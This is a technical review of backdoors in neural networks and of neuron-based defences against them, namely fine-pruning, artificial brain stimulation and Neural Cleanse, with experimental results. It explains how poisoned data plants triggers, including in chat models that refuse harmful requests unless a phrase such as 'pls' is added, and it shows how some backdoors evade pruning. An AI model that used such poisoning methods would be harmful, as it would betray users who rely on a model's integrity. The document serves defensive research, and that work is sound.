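# Finding Backdoors by Stimulating and Pruning Neurons, from Image Classifiers to Language Models

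## Backdoors, neurons and the idea of a compromised neuron

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration with a road-sign detector. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They worried that attackers could plant backdoors through the supply chain. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay an outside firm to do it or download a finished network, and they don't see what went into the training.

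Since 2018, researchers have looked for backdoors inside the network, often in single neurons, the small computing units that make up each layer. They developed this approach on image classifiers, and how well it works on language models is a newer, less settled question.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger is a yellow rectangle, and the backdoored network classifies any picture containing it as "airplane". The class the attacker wants, here "airplane", is called the target label.

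To get there, the attacker copies some of the training pictures, pastes the rectangle on to each copy, changes the copy's label to "airplane" and mixes the copies in with the untouched pictures. Training then runs as normal, adjusting the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that loss into two sums. With a single target label it reads:

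total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), t)

Here f is the network, x a clean picture with its true label y, x′ a picture with the trigger, and t the target label. The left-hand sum is small only if the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly, and the right-hand sum only if it outputs "airplane" whenever the rectangle is present. A deer may appear in both sums, labeled "deer" without the rectangle and "airplane" with it. The network can fit both only by letting the rectangle override everything else in the picture. The attacker needs to poison only a small share of the training pictures. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack, triggered by black-framed glasses, that worked more than 90% of the time after the attacker had poisoned roughly one training picture in ten thousand.

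The same method works on text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on three kinds of example: harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger phrase followed by harmful answers. The refusals serve the same purpose as the untouched pictures, teaching the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. The trigger can be as simple as the token "pls", which is used in one of the models that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built for *ToxScreen*. That model refuses when asked how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but starts to give advice when "pls" is added to the end of the question.

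Poisoning is also feasible much earlier, when a language model first learns from public web text. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

An attack is measured by its attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, and an attacker wants both to be high. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues compute it only on pictures from classes other than the target, because if the target is "airplane", a picture of an airplane would normally get that label even without the backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network handles correctly. For a refusal backdoor, that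 means still refusing harmful requests. With a language model, the ASR also depends on a judge, usually another model, that decides whether an answer shows the planted behaviour.

### Why testing on clean inputs misses it

Good accuracy on held-out clean data is no evidence of whether a network has a backdoor. Checking that accuracy measures the left-hand sum in the loss above, which the attacker's training has kept low. In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's, and for some it was slightly lower. On triggered images, the attack failed at most 0.09% of the time.

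Finding the trigger by chance is unrealistic. A full-colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, even without counting its possible positions in the image. Close guesses may not help either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real trigger, their models mostly kept refusing.

Some backdoors are a partial exception because they also affect the model's behavior when the trigger is absent. In two of the refusal backdoors that Hughes and colleagues report, the models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger. A defender who tested such requests would see that something was wrong with the model, but not that a trigger was involved.

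So the defender has to look for evidence inside the network instead. The methods in this field assume that the defender has all the weights, and can therefore run the network and read or change any value inside it. The defender also has some clean inputs, but has no trigger or poisoned data and does not know whether there is a backdoor. The number of clean inputs varies widely between methods. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, assume an ordinary held-out validation set. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use 500 pictures, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and *ABS* needs one picture per label, which for CIFAR-10 means ten. For language models, Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a failure to refuse, but has no trusted copy of the model for comparison.

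### Neurons, activations and channels

A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function σ:

h = σ(w · x + b)

The output h is the neuron's activation. In many image classifiers, σ is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has a total of 4 on inputs 3 and 1, so its activation is 4. On inputs 1 and 3, the total is −2, so the activation is zero. A neuron is dormant if its average activation over clean inputs is near zero.

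Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, where the weights form small grids called filters. The layer applies each filter at every position in the picture, producing a map of activations called a channel. All the neurons in a channel share one filter, so they respond to the same visual pattern in different places. Backdoor researchers therefore tend to treat the whole channel as one neuron, and "pruning a neuron" in a convolutional layer means permanently removing a channel. This leaves far fewer candidates to check than there are weights. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights.

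### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all language models are transformers, whose layers are structured differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In the Gaperon model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice without overwriting what is already there, first from its attention heads and then from its feed-forward block, or MLP.

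Attention heads move information between positions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "river bank", where attention carries information from "river" to the position of "bank" and so determines which kind of bank is meant. Several heads run in parallel in each layer, each with its own pattern of what to look up and what to copy.

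The MLP works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the MLP neurons, the nearest thing in a transformer to the neurons of an image classifier. In many current models each one has a gate, part of a design that *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes as an up-projection, a gating activation and a down-projection. For a single neuron i, with x the rescaled residual stream at that position, this comes to:

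aᵢ = g(vᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The vectors vᵢ and uᵢ are separate weights, and g is the gating function. When the gate is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever the other factor is. Otherwise, the layer multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by aᵢ and adds the result to the stream. The stream accumulates thousands of these vectors, and *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to trace later behaviour back to any one neuron.

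A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that was highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), one layer often contains both polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons, and neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

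Superposition is the standard explanation. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. The overlap makes features interfere slightly, which is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

This matters for backdoors because a trigger stored as an overlapping direction would leave only faint traces, spread over many neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are the natural candidates for such storage. By that reasoning, a trigger from 250 documents in a web-sized corpus looks like a good candidate, and a better one than a trigger that appears in a tenth of a small fine-tuning set. This is an inference from theory, and it needs to be backed by measurements before anyone relies on it.

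### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that planting a backdoor changes a few neurons in a way that a defender can measure without knowing the trigger. These neurons, whose activation produces the backdoor behavior, are called compromised neurons.

In *ABS*, Liu and colleagues explain why poisoning should produce compromised neurons. The training set contains the same pictures with and without the trigger, under different labels, and the trigger always looks the same. Training therefore makes the trigger a very strong feature of the target label, most likely represented by one neuron or a small set of them. Gu and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign network, where three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. Hughes and colleagues argue similarly that a language model's general abilities come from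 broad training and are spread redundantly over many components, whereas a backdoor comes from a narrow training signal and may occupy a small, separate circuit.

The road-sign evidence has an obvious limitation. Gu and colleagues could see those neurons because they had the trigger and could compare triggered pictures with clean ones. A defender can't make that comparison, so the hypothesis has to claim more, namely that compromised neurons stand out even when no trigger is present. It has three forms:

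| Claim about a compromised neuron | Method that relies on it |
|---|---|
| It stays silent on clean inputs | Fine-pruning |
| It can force one particular output when a tester sets its activation by hand | Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) |
| It is unusually sensitive to small changes in its weights | Adversarial neuron pruning |

A neuron can have one of these properties without the others. It might be only weakly active on ordinary pictures, and so pass a test for silence, yet still make the classifier output "airplane" when a tester raises its activation enough. A silent neuron may also just be unused.

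A signature's usefulness also depends on which of three jobs a defender wants it for. The first is to detect whether a model contains a backdoor, which requires clearing clean networks as well as catching backdoored ones. The second is to identify the neurons or attention heads that carry the behaviour. The third is to remove the behaviour, bringing the ASR close to zero while keeping clean accuracy about the same. Success at one job doesn't guarantee success at the next. As Guo and colleagues note, a defender can apply a removal method to every suspect model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, and a method that prunes enough neurons may remove the compromised ones without identifying them.

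Researchers who planted a backdoor themselves can measure the ASR before and after pruning, but a real defender has no triggered inputs to measure it on and has to decide when to stop pruning from clean accuracy alone.

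## Fine-pruning: removing neurons that are silent on clean inputs

The idea that compromised neurons are silent on clean inputs comes from the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues, where three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was in the picture. This is only a correlation, but a follow-up experiment gave some evidence that the neurons also cause the misbehaviour. Gu and colleagues amplified the response of those neurons and retrained the network's final layers to recognise Swedish road signs. The strongest amplification reduced the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs fell about half as much, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons were not completely separate from the network's ordinary classification of signs.

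These neurons were in the last convolutional layer. Gu and colleagues had found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of their handwritten-digit networks, but they found none in the first layer of the road-sign network. They suggest this is partly because road signs, and therefore the triggers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may need several layers to detect the trigger, as it does for other complex shapes.

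In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues turned the observation into a defence. They argued that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor on top of its normal task, and that the backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean inputs. They saw the same pattern in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network. If the pattern holds generally, a defender can disable a backdoor just by removing the idle neurons.

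### The pruning procedure

The defender runs the clean validation inputs through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes the channel with the lowest average, measures clean accuracy again, and moves on to the next lowest, stopping when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount (4% in the paper). Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features with fewer active neurons, so removing one there has a larger effect. The procedure takes little compute because the defender runs the network without training it.

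Liu and colleagues observed that pruning goes through roughly three phases. The table shows them for an invented layer of ten channels, sorted by average activation on clean inputs. Before pruning, the network has 98% clean accuracy and 100% ASR.

| Channel removed | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy afterwards | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
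| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 98% | 35% |
| 7 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 98% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 96% | 0% |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.3 | not removed | not removed |

Channels 1 to 4 are inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changes neither accuracy nor the ASR. Channels 5 to 7 carry the backdoor, so the ASR collapses as they are removed. The network uses channels 8 to 10 to classify clean inputs. Removing channel 8 lowers accuracy by two points, which is within the limit, but removing channel 9 lowers it far more, so the defender stops and keeps the version with eight channels removed.

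The defender can fill in only the columns for clean activation and clean accuracy. Nothing notable changes in those columns between channel 1 and channel 7, so the defender can't tell when the backdoor disappears. The stopping rule is therefore to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops. By then the compromised channels will already be gone if they are less active on clean inputs than the working ones, but the defender can't use the rule to check whether they are.

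### Results on faces, speech and road signs

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks.

The first network learned to recognise the faces of 1,283 people from a collection of video stills. Its trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker added the sunglasses to pictures of 180 people and relabelled those pictures as one target person. The network was 97.8% accurate on clean pictures, and in every test it identified anyone wearing the sunglasses as the target person.

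The second recognises spoken digits, and its trigger is a noise pattern added to the recording. The backdoor moves each digit up by one, so "three" becomes "four" and "nine" becomes "zero". The attacker added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones. The attack had an ASR of 77%, the lowest of the three, and a clean accuracy of 99%.

The third network finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its trigger is a Post-it note. This backdoor has no target label, because the attacker gave each poisoned sign a random wrong label and any mistake counts as a success. Liu and colleagues therefore define the ASR differently here:

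ASR = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs)

By this measure, even a network without a backdoor scores above zero, because a sticker makes a sign harder to read. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, such a network was 90% accurate on clean road signs and 82% accurate on signs with a yellow square, which gives an "ASR" of about 9%.

Pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. In each network, the ASR stayed high until the defender had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's channels, then dropped sharply. For the speech and road-sign networks, which have 256 channels in that layer, this meant removing at least 174. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point.

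These results support the claim that the compromised neurons were among those less active on clean inputs. They don't show which neurons were compromised, because pruning on this scale also removes many unused channels.

### Clean and backdoor behaviour can share neurons

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a backdoor has to use dormant neurons. They built a second version of each network in which triggered and clean inputs activate the same small set of neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input. In the other two networks, only 3% to 15% of the neurons were active.

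Without a defence, these networks were as accurate on clean inputs as the originals. The backdoors worked as well as before for faces and speech and slightly less well for road signs, where the ASR was 90% instead of 99%. Pruning was now close to useless. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR began to drop. In the speech network, getting the ASR down to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In the road-sign network, the ASR stayed high while clean accuracy fell.

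Dormancy is a side effect of how these backdoors were trained, and a backdoor can work without it. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a backdoor can share neurons with the network's normal behavior. First, a trigger can work by suppressing neurons that are normally active instead of activating silent ones. Second, a ReLU neuron can take any value from zero upwards, so it can represent one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. Averaging a neuron's activation over clean inputs can't reveal either kind of sharing.

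The pattern can also break when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The original evidence came from networks trained with a single group of settings, as Veldanda and Garg (2020) note in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*. They varied ordinary choices such as the learning rate, batch size and starting weights, and found backdoored networks whose compromised neurons were also active on clean inputs. One of these networks had a sunglasses backdoor that kept an ASR of 96% after fine-pruning. Garg also co-wrote *Fine-Pruning*, so the result is unlikely to be due to an unfair reimplementation of the method.

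### Why fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons alone

Another obvious defence is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on clean data. It takes more computation than pruning but much less than starting again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, the design used in the speech network, within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

Fine-tuning on clean data leaves the weights into and out of a dormant neuron as the attacker set them, because their gradients are zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. Suppose a ReLU neuron has activation h = max(0, w · x + b). If w · x + b is well below zero on every clean input, a slight change to w leaves h at zero, so the loss stays the same and the gradient for w is zero. The weights that carry the neuron's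 output to the next layer have gradients proportional to h, so those gradients are also zero.

Fine-pruning first prunes the neurons that are silent on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network. Against an ordinary backdoor, pruning removes most of the backdoor and fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. If the backdoor shares neurons with clean behaviour, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning can still change those neurons because they are active on clean inputs.

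Liu and colleagues measured the ASR of both versions of each network after fine-tuning and after fine-pruning:

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Road signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
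| Road signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. For the ordinary backdoors, it also improved on pruning alone in speech (2% versus 13%) and road signs (28.8% versus 35%). A defender who doesn't know which version of the backdoor they face should choose fine-pruning.

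The dormant-neuron explanation fits the road-sign results well, since fine-tuning barely weakened the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the ASR of the one with shared neurons. It doesn't fit the face results, where fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor, although its neurons were dormant on clean inputs. Fine-tuning may have changed earlier layers enough that the trigger no longer reached those neurons, but that is a guess. The speech results don't fit well either. Fine-tuning should have worked better on the backdoor with shared neurons, which are active on clean inputs, yet it left an ASR of 52%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary backdoor. Adding pruning reduced the 52% to zero, even though pruning was supposed to remove only neurons that had no part in that backdoor.

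Dormancy is therefore probably only part of why fine-tuning fails. Later work offers explanations that don't depend on it. According to *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), a backdoored network already fits clean data well, so fine-tuning on more of it changes the weights only slightly. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on clean and triggered inputs while fine-tuning networks with four different backdoors. The networks' weights often stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked, even though the fine-tuning used all the available clean data.

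Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that fine-pruning removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and they could not rule out weights from which training on clean data settles nearby with the backdoor intact. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, because at the extreme it amounts to training from scratch, but how much is enough was an open question.

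They also warn that all their networks were convolutional and used ReLU, so they could not be sure the defence applies to other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. ReLU makes dormancy easy to define because it sets every negative total to zero. Dormancy in transformer language models has to be tested separately. The results don't always carry over even among image networks. On newer object detectors, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that heavier pruning lowered the ASR only when it also ruined the detector.

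### A repair without a diagnosis

Fine-pruning is only a removal method. It takes a network and returns a modified one, with no score or verdict on whether the original had a backdoor.

It would be hard to tell from the pruning step whether a network has a backdoor, because networks without one have idle neurons too. Engineers were already pruning networks to make them faster, and they had found that they could remove a large share of neurons without harming accuracy. If channels 5 to 7 in the invented layer were merely unused, the defender's two columns would be exactly the same, with accuracy flat up to channel 7 and falling after that.

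A defender who applies fine-pruning to every suspect network will therefore also alter clean ones, which can make them less accurate. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a twin for each backdoored network, with the same settings but at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant the backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by 1.05 points on average. The drop depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. In another of their tests on networks without a backdoor, it was 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 defence papers and found that most don't discuss what happens to a clean model, although fine-pruning is the third most common baseline for new defences.

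A rise in accuracy after fine-pruning isn't evidence of a backdoor either, because the extra training can also improve a network that has none. Fine-pruning raised the clean accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ordinary backdoored road-sign network from 84.9% to 87.3%, but Xu and colleagues saw a similar gain, 1.68 points, in backdoor-free twins whose original training had used a poor learning-rate schedule.

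With no triggered inputs to test, the defender also can't tell whether the repair worked. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, fine-pruning removed a simple BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs. Against four other attacks, fine-pruning and two related defences succeeded in a total of 1 of 69 runs.

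## Artificial brain stimulation: forcing one neuron and watching the output

Fine-pruning, introduced by Kang Liu and colleagues, can't tell a defender whether a network has a backdoor. Yingqi Liu and colleagues designed artificial brain stimulation (ABS) to answer that question. The name comes from a nineteenth-century technique of passing a current through part of a brain and observing how the person or animal responds. ABS sets one neuron's activation directly, whatever the input, and records how the output changes. A compromised neuron that stays inactive on clean inputs is therefore no harder to find than an active one, provided that activating it produces the target label.

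ABS stimulates every neuron and picks the ten most suspicious. For each one, it tries to construct an image pattern that switches the neuron on. If one of these patterns makes the model give clean pictures of every class the same label, ABS reports a backdoor.

### The neuron stimulation function

ABS runs one clean picture through the network and records every activation. It then takes a neuron α, replaces its activation with a number x, holds the other neurons in the layer at their recorded values, and runs the remaining layers. The output for label i is now a function of x alone, Zᵢ(x), which Liu and colleagues call the neuron stimulation function. Each neuron has one such function for each combination of label and clean picture.

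The worked example is a small network that labels pictures as "airplane" or "car". On a clean picture, neuron α has an activation of 20 and the output for "car" is 0.1. When a tester varies α's activation, the output for "car" peaks sharply near 70, where it reaches 1.2 and the label changes to "car". The attacker's trigger is a patch that drives α to 70, but the tester finds the peak without the patch.

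In theory, one clean picture per label is enough. In a clean network, the activations that produce "car" form a local hill, so α and the other neurons must all be in the right range to produce that label. A trigger has to work on any picture, whatever the values of the other neurons, so the backdoor adds a ridge at α ≈ 70 that runs across the whole space. A tester who starts from any picture and varies only α will cross this ridge.

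In a ReLU network, Zᵢ(x) is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of straight segments. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives x with weight w, plus a fixed amount c from its bias and other inputs. Its activation is max(0, wx + c). If w is positive, the activation is zero up to x = −c/w and rises in a straight line from there. Liu and colleagues call the point where the slope changes a turn point. A neuron in the layer after that adds up several of these bent lines, and the sum is still straight between turn points. Its own ReLU can create a new turn point wherever the sum crosses zero.

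Two layers are enough to make a peak. In this invented example, two neurons in the next layer have activations max(0, x − 60) and max(0, x − 70), and the output subtracts twice the latter from the former:

output = max(0, max(0, x − 60) − 2 · max(0, x − 70))

The output is zero until x = 60, rises to 10 at x = 70, then falls to zero at x = 80 and stays there. The two neurons create the turning points at 60 and 70, and the output's ReLU creates the one at 80.

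A program can compute the whole function exactly by listing its turn points layer by layer, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with depth. With N neurons per layer, one layer can create N turn points, and the next can add N more in each interval between them, so k layers can create on the order of Nᵏ turn points. Real networks have far fewer, but the exact computation still took hours on a ResNet.

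ABS therefore samples the function: it runs the later layers on a series of values for x and records the outputs. A ReLU activation has no upper limit, so ABS needs a point at which to stop. Beyond the last turn point, every label's function is a straight line, so ABS moves outward from the recorded activation until the slopes stop changing, then takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that they stay the same.

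ABS also has to avoid missing a narrow peak between samples. If three neighbouring samples don't lie roughly on a straight line, it adds more samples between them. It also staggers the sampling points for different labels. A neuron that raises one label's output often lowers the others, so a bend in another label's function can reveal a peak that the target label's samples missed.

This search depends on ReLU's turn points. According to *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), ABS gives many false positives on spiking networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses and have no turn points.

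### Choosing ten suspects

ABS next measures how far each neuron can raise each label. The elevation is the peak of the stimulation function minus the output on the unmodified picture. ABS computes it on every clean picture that doesn't already belong to the label and keeps the smallest value:

elevation of label i = minimum over pictures of (peak of Zᵢ − original output for i)

Taking the minimum removes neurons that raise a label only on some pictures. A neuron that raises "deer" by 9 on one picture and by 0.5 on another gets an elevation of 0.5. A compromised neuron should raise the target label on every picture, because the trigger works on every picture.

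The neuron's score is its largest elevation minus its second largest. The table shows two neurons with invented elevations:

| Neuron | Airplane | Car | Deer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Strong but benign | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The benign neuron has the highest single elevation, but it raises "airplane" and "car" almost equally, as would a neuron that detects a feature shared by both classes. Liu and colleagues show a neuron like this in a real CIFAR-10 network. Ranking neurons by largest elevation alone could put such a neuron ahead of a compromised one.

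Every network has ten highest-scoring neurons, with or without a backdoor, so the score can't settle the question by itself.

### Testing a suspect by reconstructing the trigger

Stimulation can put a neuron into a state that no real picture produces. In a backdoored network that recognizes handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a benign neuron and a compromised neuron with similar stimulation functions. They then ran the network on all their inputs, including triggered ones. The benign neuron's activation never went above 1.8, and at that level it had no effect on the output. The compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4 on a triggered picture.

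A real defender has no triggered pictures, so ABS searches for a pattern that could serve as one. This is trigger reconstruction. ABS stamps a pattern on to a clean picture x, using a mask m that sets which pixels the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · pattern

It then adjusts the pattern and the mask by gradient descent to reduce this loss, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed weights:

loss = w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the suspect) + w₃ · (size of the mask)

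The w₂ term rewards patterns that strongly activate the suspect neuron. The w₁ term keeps the layer's other neurons unchanged, to match the stimulation test. The w₃ term keeps the pattern small, and the loss rises steeply if the mask exceeds a maximum size set by the defender.

Benign neurons usually fail this test because ABS can't activate them independently. Several of them respond to the same parts of a picture, so a pattern that activates one also changes others, and the label's output doesn't rise as it did under stimulation. A compromised neuron has been trained to respond to the trigger regardless of the rest of the picture, so a pattern can activate it with much less effect on other neurons. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, patterns built for compromised neurons raised the label's output from −0.43 to 9.17 on average, while patterns built for the other suspected neurons raised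 it only from −0.45 to 0.93.

The loss above doesn't include the label, so it is informative when a pattern optimized to activate the neuron also changes the network's answer. In the version Liu released for a later competition, the loss also favors a higher output for the target label. This improved performance but made the change of label a less independent check.

Some triggers alter the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does. For these, ABS searches for a simple transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. A similarity score in the loss keeps the result close to the original picture.

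ABS uses 30% of the clean pictures to reconstruct each trigger and the rest to test it. The main measure is the trigger's success rate, the share of test pictures that the model assigns to the target label when the trigger is applied. ABS compares this rate with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons and reports a backdoor if the rate is an outlier.

### Results on 321 networks

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 benign networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. Most earlier defences had been tested on fewer than ten networks. Liu's team trained 170 of the backdoored networks and took the other seven from earlier work. The triggers included coloured patches, faint perturbations spread over the picture and two Instagram filters. ABS used one clean picture per label.

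For nearly every combination of network and trigger, the reconstructed trigger's success rate was between 90% and 100%. The lowest rate, 77%, came from a road-sign detector, and a benign version of the same detector scored 5%.

Some benign networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, reached 80%, which is uncomfortably close to the backdoored ones. In one of the two architectures involved, only 2 of 20 networks scored that high and most were below 65%. The patterns that Liu and colleagues show from such networks look like deer antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some networks learn the connection so strongly that adding antlers to a picture of something else changes its label to "deer". The weakness ABS found in these networks is real, but it came from ordinary training rather than an attack.

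Most backdoored networks had several compromised neurons, with group averages between two and eight. A trigger reconstructed from any one of them worked, and using them all together didn't produce a visibly better trigger. ABS can therefore succeed even when a backdoor uses many neurons, as long as one of them alone can produce the target label.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection, half for estimating age and half for classifying gender, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. They tested each reconstructed trigger on 1,000 pictures. For one age network, the trigger sent 88.1% of the pictures to the group aged 25 to 32, while the next-highest age network reached only 57%. For one gender network, the trigger sent 85.9% to "female", but several other gender networks scored around 80%. Liu and colleagues considered the age network suspicious, or at least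 faulty, but they couldn't tell from the scan whether anyone had tampered with it.

### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, had already used trigger reconstruction to detect backdoors, but without using neurons to guide the search. For each label t, they look for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify every clean picture as t. They do this by minimising:

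L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

L, f and x′ mean the same as before, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much that size counts. It takes a large pattern to make a clean network label every picture "airplane", but a pattern the size of the trigger is enough if the network has an "airplane" backdoor. A label is therefore suspicious if its pattern is much smaller than those of the other labels.

To decide what counts as much smaller, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index, which is the distance between a pattern's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. They flag a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six of their backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

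Liu and colleagues ran both methods on their own networks. The ranges below cover the different architectures:

| Dataset and trigger | ABS, one picture per label | Neural Cleanse, one picture per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch or perturbation | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| Road signs, patch or perturbation | 98–100% | 22–33% | 60–78% |
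| Road signs, filter | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

The table omits one road-sign network from Wang and colleagues' own work. Neural Cleanse detected it with the full training set but not with only one picture per label.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse. The ABS column shows the average success of the triggers ABS reconstructed, whereas the other columns show how often Neural Cleanse identified the target label. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the picture, which is difficult for Neural Cleanse. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those at 6%, and none of the larger ones. The limit depends on the dataset, as Wang and colleagues detected triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in their face-recognition network.

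Even so, ABS has a clear advantage when the defender has few pictures. With only ten, an unguided search can easily find some small pattern that happens to work on all of them. It can also find an ordinary feature of the target class instead of the trigger. When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points on a network with the yellow-rectangle backdoor, it recovered something like the rectangle 60% of the time and something like an airplane's wing 40% of the time.

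ABS has its own difficulty with trigger size, because the defender has to choose the maximum mask size. The reconstructed trigger's success rate was 85% or higher when this maximum was at least as large as the trigger, but fell to 8% when the trigger covered 6% of the picture and the maximum was 2%.

The running times differ most for networks with many labels:

| Network | Labels | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
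|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 21 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Road signs, ResNet110 | 43 | 26 minutes | 14 hours |
| Faces, VGG | 2,622 | 5 hours | unfinished after 96 hours |

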